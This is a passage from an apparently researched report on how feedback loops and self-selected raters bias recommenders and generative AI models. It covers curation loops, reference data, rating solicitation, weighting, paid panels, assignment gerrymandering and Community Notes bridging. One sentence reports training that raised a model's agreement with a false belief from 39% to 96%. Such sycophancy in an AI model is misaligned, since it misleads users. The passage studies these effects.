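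The researchers paired users with similar tastes and measured how far their choices overlapped. Some overlap is desirable, so they compared it with what perfect recommendations would have produced. When they trained a recommender once, the overlap rose slightly above this ideal and then returned to it. When they retrained it every round, the overlap kept growing, but users didn't like their items any better. This happened with all four standard methods they tested. The users who benefited least from the site were generally those whose choices had become most like those of the user they were paired with.

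The simulated users kept the same tastes, and none left. The recommender treated their clicks as evidence of taste, although the clicks also reflected its own rankings. Chaney and colleagues add that a test based on old clicks favours recommenders similar to the one that collected those clicks, and can therefore hide the problem.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if tastes do change. In a typical case, a user's interest in an item rises slightly each time they click on it and falls slightly each time they ignore it. The chance of a click is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1, and 88% at 2. If each click raises the interest by 0.01 and each ignored showing lowers it by 0.01, an interest of 1 grows by an average of 0.0046 per showing and an interest of 2 by 0.0076. Strong interests therefore grow faster than weak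 ones, and dislikes deepen in the same way.

In the simulations, the recommenders with the most information about the user drove interests to extremes fastest. Showing items at random slowed the process but didn't stop it. The researchers' most reliable remedy was to keep adding new items and limit how often the user saw each one. These results assume that clicking on something makes people want more of it; if people got bored instead, their interest would fall back.

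Evidence from real sites is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the films recommended to users and the films they responded to became less varied over time. They also cite a Facebook study in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to surround them with like-minded views. Annie Chen and colleagues' 2023 audit of YouTube found that extreme videos mostly reached people who were already looking for them.

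The YouTube finding is less reassuring for AI models because YouTube gives each user a separate feed, so one person's taste for extreme videos mainly affects what that person sees. Everyone who uses an image generator tuned on its community's ratings gets the same model, so if enthusiasts seek out more and more dramatic pictures, other users will get them too.

### When badly served users leave

Retraining can also increase a bias by changing who remains to give feedback. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this by assuming that people are more likely to leave a service that works badly for them. For each group of users,

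next round's users = present users × share who stay + newcomers

Suppose 100 fans of bold pictures and 100 fans of plain ones join an image generator every month. If 85% of each group stays from one month to the next, both groups settle at about 667 users. If the generator suits fans of bold pictures slightly better, so that 90% of them stay and 80% of the others do, the groups settle at 1,000 and 500. A developer who tunes for the average user will then make the pictures bolder. If that changes the monthly retention rates to 95% and 70%, the groups settle at 2,000 and about 333, and fans of bold pictures make up six in seven users, up from half when the rates were equal.

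This example has a steady supply of newcomers with balanced tastes, unlike the earlier one with five groups of users. The newcomers keep the plain fans from disappearing but don't restore the balance. The paper shows that even a model that treats groups about equally at first can become unfair in this way if its developers keep minimising the average error among current users.

### Two styles in a curation loop

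A generator's own pictures can become its training data. Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects pictures chosen this way. If developers repeatedly retrain a model on those of its own outputs that people picked, they have created a curation loop. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. In its simplest form,

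new share of an output = old share × pick rate

The pick rate is how often people pick the output divided by how often they would pick it at random, so a pick rate of 1 leaves its share unchanged.

Suppose a generator makes dramatic and plain pictures in equal numbers. People choose between two pictures at a time, and when the pair is mixed they pick the dramatic one 60% of the time. Let p be the share of dramatic pictures. A dramatic picture meets another dramatic one with probability p and wins half of those contests. It meets a plain one with probability 1 − p and wins 60% of those. Random picking would choose it half the time, so its pick rate is double its chance of winning, or p + 1.2(1 − p). The new share is

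p × [p + 1.2(1 − p)] = 1.2p − 0.2p²

The share of dramatic pictures starts at 50% and rises to 55%, 60% and 65% over the first three rounds. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. People's tastes haven't changed, and they would still pick the plain picture from four mixed pairs in ten. Plain pictures nearly disappear because each round starts from the previous round's result.

How fast the share of dramatic pictures grows depends on how strongly people prefer them and how many pictures they choose from. If people preferred dramatic pictures by only 51 to 49, the share would be about 55% after ten rounds and 88% after about a hundred. A slight bias may therefore do little harm over the life of a real product. If people had the original tastes but chose from four pictures instead of two, the first round would move the share to 57.5% instead of 55%.

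If people could choose from a very large number of pictures, ten rounds of the loop would have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning ten times as strong. In the sycophancy example, training ten times as strong raised agreement with a false belief from 39% to 96%. A developer might never choose such strong training in one step but could reach the same result through ten mild rounds.

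Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a model is repeatedly retrained on the outputs raters pick, its outputs appeal more to those raters on average each round, until only the most appealing kind remains. A developer who tracked only raters' approval would see steady improvement while the outputs became less varied. If the raters were enthusiasts, the model would end up producing only their favourite style, even if most other users preferred a different one.

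### How reference data limits the shift

Developers can slow or stop this process by adding reference data, which comes from outside the loop, to each round of retraining. If m is the share of training data that comes from outside,

new share = m × share in the reference data + (1 − m) × old share × pick rate

The table applies this to the two styles, with reference data that is half dramatic and half plain.

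| Reference data in each round | Dramatic pictures after ten rounds | Dramatic pictures in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% | 79% |
| 20% | 66% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |

Even a small amount of reference data keeps plain pictures from vanishing, because it puts some back in every round, but it doesn't remove the bias. With half the data from outside the loop, 55% of the model's pictures are still dramatic, the level the loop alone would reach after one round.

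The reference data also has to be balanced. If 70% of it were dramatic, a model that took half its data from outside would settle at 74%. Balanced data may be hard to find, because people post the generated pictures they like, and large web collections already contain some of them. A developer could download "outside" data that includes favourites from earlier rounds of the same loop.

Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how far a model can move from its reference data. The limit applies only if reference data makes up more than half of the data in each round when people choose between two outputs, or more than three-quarters when they choose among four. Smaller amounts can still help, as the table shows, but the proof doesn't cover them.

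Reference data is a weaker defence against people who try to steer the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated raters who deliberately made harmful picks. Adding real images moved the model's output closer to the mix found in real data, but a limited number of them didn't protect the model from the attack.

### What the experiments tested

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A program that recognises the classes stood in for human raters. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and the researchers retrained it on the 2,500 that won the simulated comparisons. When the program rewarded pictures that looked like airplanes, the generator was making almost nothing else after ten rounds.

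In another test, the program rewarded any picture it could classify confidently, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the program recognised some classes more easily than others. This is closer to what might happen with volunteers. Raters who only wanted sharp, well-composed pictures could remove subjects that are hard to draw sharply, even if none of them disliked those subjects. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

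A retraining loop can also compound gains if it selects for something everyone wants. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly gave a small language model planning problems and retrained it on the ones it had solved, counting a plan only if it worked. Within five generations, the model solved more than twice as many problems as the original in all three areas tested. Volunteers' picks may also improve a model as long as they are removing obvious faults.

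### Raters who disagree

Real raters have more varied tastes than one recognition program. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended the theory by adding random variation to how much each output appeals to people. Without reference data, the model still ends up making only the outputs with the highest average appeal.

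A tiny change in average tastes can also reverse the outcome. In the two-style example, a 51 to 49 preference for dramatic pictures eventually leads the model to produce only dramatic ones, while a 49 to 51 split leads it to produce none. If half the data is balanced reference data, the same change in taste moves the long-run share only from 50.5% to 49.5%. A slight over-representation of enthusiasts could therefore determine the outcome of a loop that runs long enough without outside data, but it would hardly matter in a loop with plenty of it.

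Zhao and colleagues prove this stability when the reference data exceeds the same thresholds as before, a half for pairs and three-quarters for sets of four. Their work is purely mathematical. They draw the variation separately for each output, which suits scattered disagreement better than two lasting camps, such as people who always want drama and people who never do.

### When tastes follow the model

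People may also come to like whatever they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets raters' tastes move toward the model's latest output after each round. Without reference data, this can cause lock-in, in which an output with an early advantage permanently dominates because its popularity shapes the tastes that keep it popular.

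Suppose that people's preference for dramatic pictures always matches how common they are. If 52% of the generator's pictures are dramatic, people choose the dramatic picture in 52% of pairs that contain one dramatic and one plain picture. Each round of retraining then changes the share of dramatic pictures from p to 3p² − 2p³, so it rises from 52% to 53% after one round, 65% after five and 99.8% after ten. If the share started at 48%, plain pictures would take over to the same extent. A small chance difference at the start would therefore decide the generator's style, and people would come to sincerely prefer whichever style took over.

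If half of each round's data were balanced reference data, the early lead would shrink to nothing. If only a tenth were, the lead would grow until dramatic pictures made up 94% of the total. In this example, reference data must make up at least a third of each round's data to prevent lock-in.

Wei and colleagues' theorem guarantees lock-in only for an output that already dominates. If the outputs have nothing in common, the theorem requires that one of them make up more than 87.5% of the total at the start and that people's tastes already be close to it. Neither the theorem nor their tests show that a small lead grows into a large one.

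In the main experiment, about 10% of a CIFAR-10 generator's pictures were airplanes at the start, and the simulated raters initially liked only airplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of the pictures were airplanes. When the raters started with a taste for cats, cats came to dominate. The raters' tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, so they still had about four-fifths of their original taste at the end. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of a strong taste that hardly changed.

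When 90% of the data came from a balanced reference set, the ten classes stayed close to equal whichever taste the raters began with. But with preferences as strong as those in the experiment, the mathematical guarantee applies only if the picked pictures make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The researchers acknowledge that this condition is conservative, and the experiment suggests that a model can tolerate much more picked data.

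A smaller share of reference data can also work better if it is chosen carefully. The raters again began by preferring only airplanes, and the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. When half the data came from outside, drawn evenly from all ten classes, all four ended below 8%, the lowest at 5.9%. When only a third came from outside but was chosen to protect these four classes, they ended between 8.4% and 11.3%. To do the same, a developer would have to decide which kinds of output to protect, and notice that a style was at risk before it disappeared.

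The researchers also ran the loop with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on news stories about four topics. Neither experiment included human raters, so how quickly real people's tastes follow a model remains unknown.

### When models learn from one another

Volunteers' picks can influence models that the volunteers have never used. If fans of one image generator post their favourite pictures online, another company may train its model on those pictures. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that learn from each other's output as well as their own.

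The researchers gave two small image generators simulated raters with opposite tastes, one for warm colours and the other for cool ones. In each round, each generator trained on 4,000 real pictures and 4,000 generated pictures that raters had picked, some of which could come from the other generator. The researchers then gave the warm generator another 2,000 picked pictures per round. These moved it closer to its own raters' taste if no more than 30% of its generated training pictures came from the cool generator, and further away if the share was larger.

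A company that collects more picks may therefore get a model that suits its own community less well, if too many of those picks come from outside that community. Contact with a community that has opposite tastes could reduce drift by diluting enthusiasts' influence, but communities with the same taste for dramatic light could increase it by reinforcing one another across several products. Zhang and colleagues didn't test models whose raters agreed.

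### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

No published study appears to follow a deployed model through many rounds of tuning on volunteers' feedback. Han and colleagues tested only one round of tuning on hearts. After it, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. If Meta had retrained on the new hearts, conversations of these kinds would probably have influenced the next version more than they did the first.

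The closest thing to a long record of repeated retraining is Nie and colleagues' account of Meta's character chatbot from January 2024 to April 2025. Trained annotators supplied the chatbot's main reward, so the record can't show what volunteers' ratings would have done alone. But later versions learned partly from users' conversations with earlier ones, so the process did involve a feedback loop.

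Emoji use shows how a habit can grow in such a loop. Nie and colleagues report that it rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions. The team then changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji became less common. The share of replies containing emoji was still more than three times as high in the last version as in the first. Some of that increase may have been welcome, since the first version may have used too few for friendly chat.

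The team also tested whether the reward model caused the increase, by removing all emoji from replies before scoring. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply over 120 steps of training. The conversations it trained on already contained emoji, and language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages. A habit can therefore grow from one version to the next even when it doesn't affect the reward model's scores, so correcting the ratings alone may not be enough.

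Old ratings also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted about 73% of annotators' choices in that month's batch of existing conversations, but only 57% in October's, where guessing would get 50%. After the team added October's ratings, the figure for that batch rose to 72%. A developer therefore can't collect one balanced set of ratings and rely on it for years. Each new version needs new ratings, and self-selection can affect the result each time.

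The failure of the twelfth version suggests how a developer might catch a problem early. The reward model scored that version highly on users' conversations but preferred it only 43.7% of the time on conversations with internal testers. The team now treats a large gap between the two scores, or an unusually high score on either, as a warning. It also aims to keep predicted win rates below 65% so that no single version changes too much. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement began to rise again.

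Emoji use declined because employees were counting emoji and stepped in, although Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting. The team tracked about a dozen qualities, including length, lists, refusals and preachiness. Retraining could have made an untracked habit more common over many versions before anyone noticed.

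## Whether recruiting and weighting raters differently removes the bias

According to the fourth view, self-selection is a design fault that developers can correct. A developer that needs fresh ratings for each new version, as Meta did for its character chatbot, has repeated chances to collect them differently. The simplest corrections keep human ratings but change who gives them or how much each one counts. A developer can ask for ratings from users who don't usually give them, weight the ratings it already has, pay a panel, or control who judges what.

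### Asking people who stay silent

Most evidence on asking people for ratings comes from online reviews. In *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2022) argue that people with moderate experiences are more likely than others to drop out of reviewing, which leaves mostly extreme ratings. In their field experiment, emailing people to ask for a review, without offering a reward, made ratings less extreme.

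Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had a private measure of customers' satisfaction, including that of customers who never posted a review. Review requests led all kinds of customers to review more, but had the largest effect on those with moderate experiences. Public ratings became more representative, although extreme experiences were still over-represented. Requests on a company's own website also reduced one-star reviews on an outside site.

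People who respond to a request may also be happier than those who volunteer. Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse (2017), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Online Review Systems*, found that when four online retailers emailed invitations to review, a new group of verified buyers responded and gave ratings up to half a star higher than people who reviewed unasked.

The largest recent study concerns Steam, a shop for PC games where players either recommend a game or don't. On October 30, 2019, Steam's app began asking people to review games they had recently played. Valve, which owns Steam, doesn't publish when the request appears, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) inferred the timing in *Ask More, Hear Less* from 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the change, 11,163 reviews came from people who had played for 180 minutes and 2,316 from people who had played for 179. Before the change,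 the figures were 3,390 and 3,255.

Because reviews jumped sharply at three hours, the researchers could compare those written just before and just after that point. Players wrote 4.25 times as many reviews in the half hour after it as in the half hour before. About 96% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 86% of the earlier ones. Players who reviewed unasked were therefore more critical than those who needed a reminder.

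The added reviews probably made the ratings more representative of people who kept playing, but not of everyone who tried the game, because anyone who gave up after an hour never saw the request. Before Steam introduced the request, only 65% of reviews written in the first two hours were positive.

The request also made the ratings less sensitive to changes in a game. Before it was introduced, when the positive share of reviews from the first two hours of play fell by 10 points in a month, the share among players with three to four hours tended to fall by about 7 points. Afterwards, that drop was only about 2 points. Among players with two to three hours, who hadn't yet reached the request, the drop shrank only from about 8 points to 6.

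Chen and colleagues attribute this to two causes of roughly equal size. The added reviews responded only about half as much as voluntary ones, perhaps because people who answer a request report their general opinion, while people who volunteer often have something new to report. The higher scores also left less room for movement. Halving the ratio of positive to negative reviews lowers a game's score by 13 points if 80% of its reviews were positive, but by less than 5 points if 95% were.

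Rating categories with fixed boundaries, like those behind Steam's "Mostly Negative" label, therefore detected downturns less often. For reviews just above three hours of play, they detected 42% of downturns before the change and only 12% after it. The reviews as a whole were not detectably less informative, because having more of them reduced random error. The overall score also still fell when developers admitted to serious failures such as outages. It dropped by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 before the change, though the 2.9 figure covers only 25 failures.

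Chen and colleagues expect similar effects from feedback buttons on AI assistants but have no evidence from those buttons. If the pattern holds, a company that asks only long-standing users will hear mostly from people who like its chatbot, and a harmful update may barely lower their approval. The company would need to set a new alarm level and keep requested ratings separate from volunteered ones. It could also survey a random sample of users or people who recently stopped using the chatbot.

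### Counting some ratings more than others

A developer can also reweight the ratings it already has. In post-stratification, it sorts raters into groups, such as age bands, and weights each group's ratings to match its share of the target population. In inverse-propensity weighting, it estimates each person's chance of rating and weights their ratings by one divided by that chance. If someone had a one in 20 chance of rating, each of their ratings counts 20 times, because it represents 20 similar people.

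The two methods give the same result if the chances of rating are estimated from the same groups. Inverse-propensity weighting is more flexible because a statistical model can estimate those chances from many traits. Either set of weights can also be used to train a reward model, with each recorded choice adjusting the model's scores in proportion to its weight. Both methods change how much each rater counts, whereas the BoardGameGeek correction adjusted the scores of games.

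Suppose an image generator has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older users. Enthusiasts make up 30% of the younger group and 10% of the older one. Half of all enthusiasts rate pictures, compared with 5% of other users. In both groups, 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of other users prefer bold pictures.

| Group | Users | Raters | Raters who choose bold | Weight using age | Weight using age and enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
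| Younger enthusiasts | 300 | 150 | 120 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Other younger users | 700 | 35 | 14 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Older enthusiasts | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10.5 | 2 |
| Other older users | 900 | 45 | 18 | 10.5 | 20 |

Without weights, bold pictures win 192 of 280 votes, or 69%. Weighting by age lowers this only to 67%, although just 48% of all users prefer bold pictures. The age weights make the two age groups count equally, but enthusiasts still dominate the votes within each. Weighting by enthusiasm as well gives the correct 48%.

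Companies rarely record enthusiasm, which makes it hard to weight for. They do know how often people use a product, whether they pay for it and how many ratings they give, including people who give none. Weights based on activity would help if the most active users also had unusual tastes. But one person may use an image generator every day because they love its style, and another because their job requires it.

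Weighting can't represent a group that supplied no ratings. If everyone who wanted plain pictures has left, the data contains none of their opinions to weight.

Large weights also make the result less precise, because a few people's answers count for a lot. A standard approximation is

effective number of ratings = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

With the weights that use enthusiasm, this gives 2,000² / (200 × 2² + 80 × 20²), or about 122, so the 280 ratings are only about as precise as 122 equally weighted ratings. Removing an error of 21 points is usually worth that loss of precision.

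Weighting can also limit the influence of a few prolific raters. If a developer divides each rating's weight by the number of ratings its rater gave, every rater counts equally. In the Simulacra dataset, this would cut the 50 busiest raters' share of the total weight from 87.4% to 17%. The developer needs to know who gave each rating to do this.

### Paying a panel

Payment gives people with little interest in AI a reason to take part. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe an early attempt at a broad panel in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a marketplace for paid online studies, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants were born in 75 countries. Two groups, one in Britain and one in the United States, roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and quotas spread the rest across other regions.

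Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models about subjects of their choice. At the start of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models. The rankings depended on who was rating. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this is noise, since samples of 100 people often ranked the top ten differently.

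The panel also ranked OpenAI's GPT models much lower than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences in the people, subjects or incentives may explain this. PRISM steered people toward values and controversy, while Arena's visitors often asked for help with tasks such as programming. PRISM also told the models to limit answers to 50 words, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who did the rating.

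Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters to other people. They repeatedly drew small groups from the panel, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups usually chose better. In the American data, all-male groups chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size.

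Groups of 100 white participants, however, seemed to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than representative groups' choices did, while leaving non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others, so a perfectly representative panel still couldn't find one model that most people preferred.

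Community Alignment, the five-country dataset whose panel showed almost no preference for agreement, is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the researchers wanted participants to match each country's AI users by age, sex, education and ethnicity. The first round of recruitment, in spring 2025, missed these targets, so they ran another that autumn aimed at under-represented groups.

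The final sample was still uneven. In India, 69% of participants were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, and half the French participants had at least some postgraduate education. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. They then selected 2,215 participants who roughly matched the targets for age, sex and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education as closely.

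The same project included a separate survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to represent adults in the same five countries. Each person chose among answers to 20 everyday requests, such as how to give a wedding toast. Some answers stressed religion and tradition, and others stressed reason and personal choice. People within each country disagreed widely, but the overall patterns were similar across countries. A panel with the right number of people from each country could therefore still be badly wrong if it recruited an unusual group within each country.

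The survey also showed a problem that better recruitment can't fix, because people can only choose from the answers they see. When a model wrote four ordinary answers to the same requests, the set included a traditional one only about 15% of the time. When the researchers told a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The researchers also trained models on the choices of an AI judge that picked answers fitting a particular set of values. The models usually learned those values much better when the judge chose from the varied answers than from ordinary ones.

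Survey participants often preferred ordinary answers, choosing a standard Llama answer over three alternatives 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The paper's main analysis left these choices out, so its estimate that models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences probably overstates the mismatch.

Paid panels are self-selected too. Prolific's participants signed up for the site and then chose the study, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that these participants' incentives may differ from other people's. But 10% of PRISM's participants said they weren't familiar with language models at all, and such people are unlikely to spend time on a voting site. Someone who rates answers for £9 an hour probably also has less reason than a fan to prefer one style of answer. A paid panel therefore weakens the link between wanting to rate and wanting a particular result,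 but may not remove it.

### Choosing who judges what

Even a representative panel can produce a biased model if someone chooses who judges each item. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, name this after the practice of drawing voting districts to favour one side. In their example, Alice tends to call health answers unsafe, and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe. If Alice judges a health answer and Bob a political one, they will probably call both unsafe. If they swap, they will probably call both safe. In either case, Alice and Bob judge honestly and each judges one answer.

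The researchers wrote a program that used people's past judgments to predict how each would judge new items. It then assigned people to items to make the total predicted score as high or as low as possible, while everyone kept the same workload and every item got the same number of judges. The program relies on people who are harsh about some subjects and lenient about others, because someone who is equally harsh about everything has the same effect on the total wherever they are assigned.

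Liu and colleagues tested this on existing datasets in which each person had judged many items. For each way of assigning items to people, they used only the judgments it would have collected. In the most extreme case, 104 people each judged three chatbot conversations. A model trained on judgments from neutral assignment flagged 15.64% of new conversations as unsafe, while one trained on judgments from steered assignment flagged 72.37%.

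The effect was smaller in three other tests on chatbot conversations, where steering raised the share flagged by about 5 to 9 percentage points, and one of those increases could be due to chance. With only three judges per conversation, results also varied without steering. In one test, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of conversations on average. The study shows that equal workloads don't prevent manipulation, but not that a company could usually achieve a change as large as the first.

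The clearest evidence for a remedy comes from 48 people's ratings of danger in road videos. Choosing which people rated which videos to push scores up for one model and down for another made the models' scores differ by 7.04 points out of 100. The difference fell to 2.76 points when a public rule that ignored past judgments determined half of the assignments. Requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar items also reduced the difference for road videos, but had no clear benefit for chatbot conversations.

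Volunteers can create a similar problem without anyone planning it, because they often choose what they judge. If fans of horror rate most of the horror pictures and fans of landscapes rate most of the landscapes, the model learns each group's taste for its own subject. Checking that every person and every picture has the same number of ratings wouldn't reveal this. A developer could reduce the problem by assigning pictures at random, as long as volunteers can't easily skip the ones that bore them.

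### What each method costs

*Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research on ratings, stresses that different biases need different remedies and that reducing one can increase another. The table compares the biases each method may reduce or increase.

| Method | Distortion it reduces | Main cost | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking silent users | Missing moderate opinions | Interruptions for users, and ratings that react less to changes | People who have left or who ignore the request |
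| Weighting by traits | Over-representation of recorded groups | Less precise results | Unrecorded enthusiasm |
| Giving each person equal weight | Capture by the busiest raters | A record of who gave each rating | Unusual tastes shared by most raters |
| Paying a panel | Dependence on enthusiasts | Wages and recruitment | People who don't join panels |
| Assigning items at random | Influence from who judges what | Less freedom for volunteers | Bias in who takes part |

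Weighting is the cheapest option for a company that already keeps user accounts, but it is also the easiest to trust too much, because enthusiasm the company hasn't recorded can still distort the result. A panel costs more, but not necessarily much more. At Community Alignment's rates, paying 400 people for an hour's work would cost $11,200 to $36,000. If the panel were close to a random sample, its estimate of an evenly divided preference would typically be off by 2.5 percentage points.

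A developer could therefore use a small panel to check the ratings of a much larger group of volunteers. Both groups would judge some of the same pairs, assigned at random. The developer could keep using the volunteers' cheap ratings on questions where the groups agreed, perhaps which hand has the right number of fingers, and rely on the panel where they disagreed, perhaps on how dramatic the light should be.

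## Whether combining votes differently limits the dominant group

A developer that has to accept every volunteer rater can still change how it combines their votes. One way is bridging, which gives more weight to approval shared by people who usually disagree, so a large faction can't win by numbers alone. Community Notes is the best-documented example.

### How bridging scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which they developed when X was still Twitter. A rating counts as 1 if the member found the note helpful and 0 if not. The algorithm predicts each rating as

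predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ is the overall tendency to call notes helpful, i_user is how generous this rater is, and i_note is how helpful the note seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The two f terms are the rater's and the note's positions on a single axis. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

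This is nearly the same formula that McAuley and Leskovec used for beer. A recommender would use the last term to find notes that suit each person. Community Notes uses it to account for partisanship, then judges the note by i_note alone. The 2022 version shows a note to the public if i_note is at least 0.40, marks it as unhelpful if i_note is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise marks it as needing more ratings.

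The algorithm infers the axis from which raters agree with each other, without any labels for which side they are on. It does this by adjusting all the terms until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), the axis on X closely matches politics, with left-leaning raters at negative positions and right-leaning raters at positive ones.

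Suppose 90 raters are at +1 and 10 are at −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.5. The table shows the plain average and the bridging score for four notes.

| Note | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | Plain average | Bridging score (i_note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.00 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| C | 45 | 10 | 55% | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.00 |

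Notes A and B have the same plain average, but only B scores above 0.40. A note's score is the predicted rating from someone at position zero, halfway between the camps, minus μ. For note B, the camps' averages are 89% and 100%, so the prediction is 0.94 and the score is 0.44. The camp of ten therefore counts as much as the camp of ninety. The ten can block a note but can't get one displayed by themselves, as note D shows.

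The 90 also can't win by rating a note before the others do. The fitting process penalises large values five times more heavily for i_note than for the positions. If only the 90 have rated and all of them approve, the fit with the lowest penalty attributes five-sixths of the approval to shared viewpoint, which leaves a score of about 0.08.

The protection depends on where the algorithm places zero. If it had put the 90 at 0.2 and the 10 at −1.8, the camps would be just as far apart, but zero would lie close to the majority. Notes A and B would then both score about 0.40, and bridging would distinguish them no better than a plain average. A developer using the method with a lopsided crowd of enthusiasts would have to check where zero falls.

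The 2022 version also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had matched fewer than two-thirds of the provisional verdicts, along with authors whose notes had done badly. This removed about half of all raters and ratings. The filter excluded careless raters, but probably also some people who often disagreed with the consensus for good reasons.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes, report in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that the formula was still the core of the system in 2025. The number of ratings a note needs in practice has risen. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, put the effective minimum for display at ten.

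### What people outside the program thought

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the notes that bridging selects appeal to people who don't rate notes. They surveyed random samples of Twitter users outside the program, showing some a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note.

In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of votes to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%, no more than the average for all the notes tested. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three points more helpful than notes chosen in other ways, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

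That survey is the most direct evidence that bridging beats a simple count, but it probably overstates the method's advantage. The researchers used its results to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison has usually benefited from some luck. In a new survey in April 2022, bridging notes reduced agreement by 26%. The effect may also have been smaller because the minimum score for including a note in that survey was lower than the minimum for public display. The second survey didn't retest the 84% rule.

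In that survey, 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. Bridging had therefore narrowed the gap between the parties but not closed it.

Notes also affect what people share. In an experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets than people who didn't. Miller and colleagues cite later studies in which notes cut reposts by 46% and the spread of misleading posts by 62%. They also cite a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. These results show that the displayed notes are useful, but they don't show that another way of combining votes would have chosen worse ones.

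### Notes that never appear

A study of all 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), found that more than 90% were never shown to the public. The share displayed is slightly higher when counted by post, because several people may propose notes on the same post. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, cite a finding that 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, after an average of 26 hours.

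Delays in showing notes matter because people see most posts within hours. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

Bridging is only part of the reason X doesn't display more notes. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, and a shortage of raters is enough to explain why X hadn't displayed those. X also can't display a note until someone writes one.

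On divisive subjects, though, the rule can keep accurate notes from being shown. Columbia Journalism Review points out that such programs depend on people with opposing views agreeing that a post is misleading, which often doesn't happen. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on false claims about the 2024 US election never reached users.

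X can leave a disputed note hidden, but a chatbot has to answer the question it is asked. If developers used bridging scores as a reward, answers that one side disliked would score poorly even when they were true, and training would make the chatbot less likely to give them.

### Disagreements that the axis misses

Community Notes originally used only one axis because adding a second reduced the typical prediction error only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073. Bridging can therefore protect a minority only if that group disagrees with the majority along that axis.

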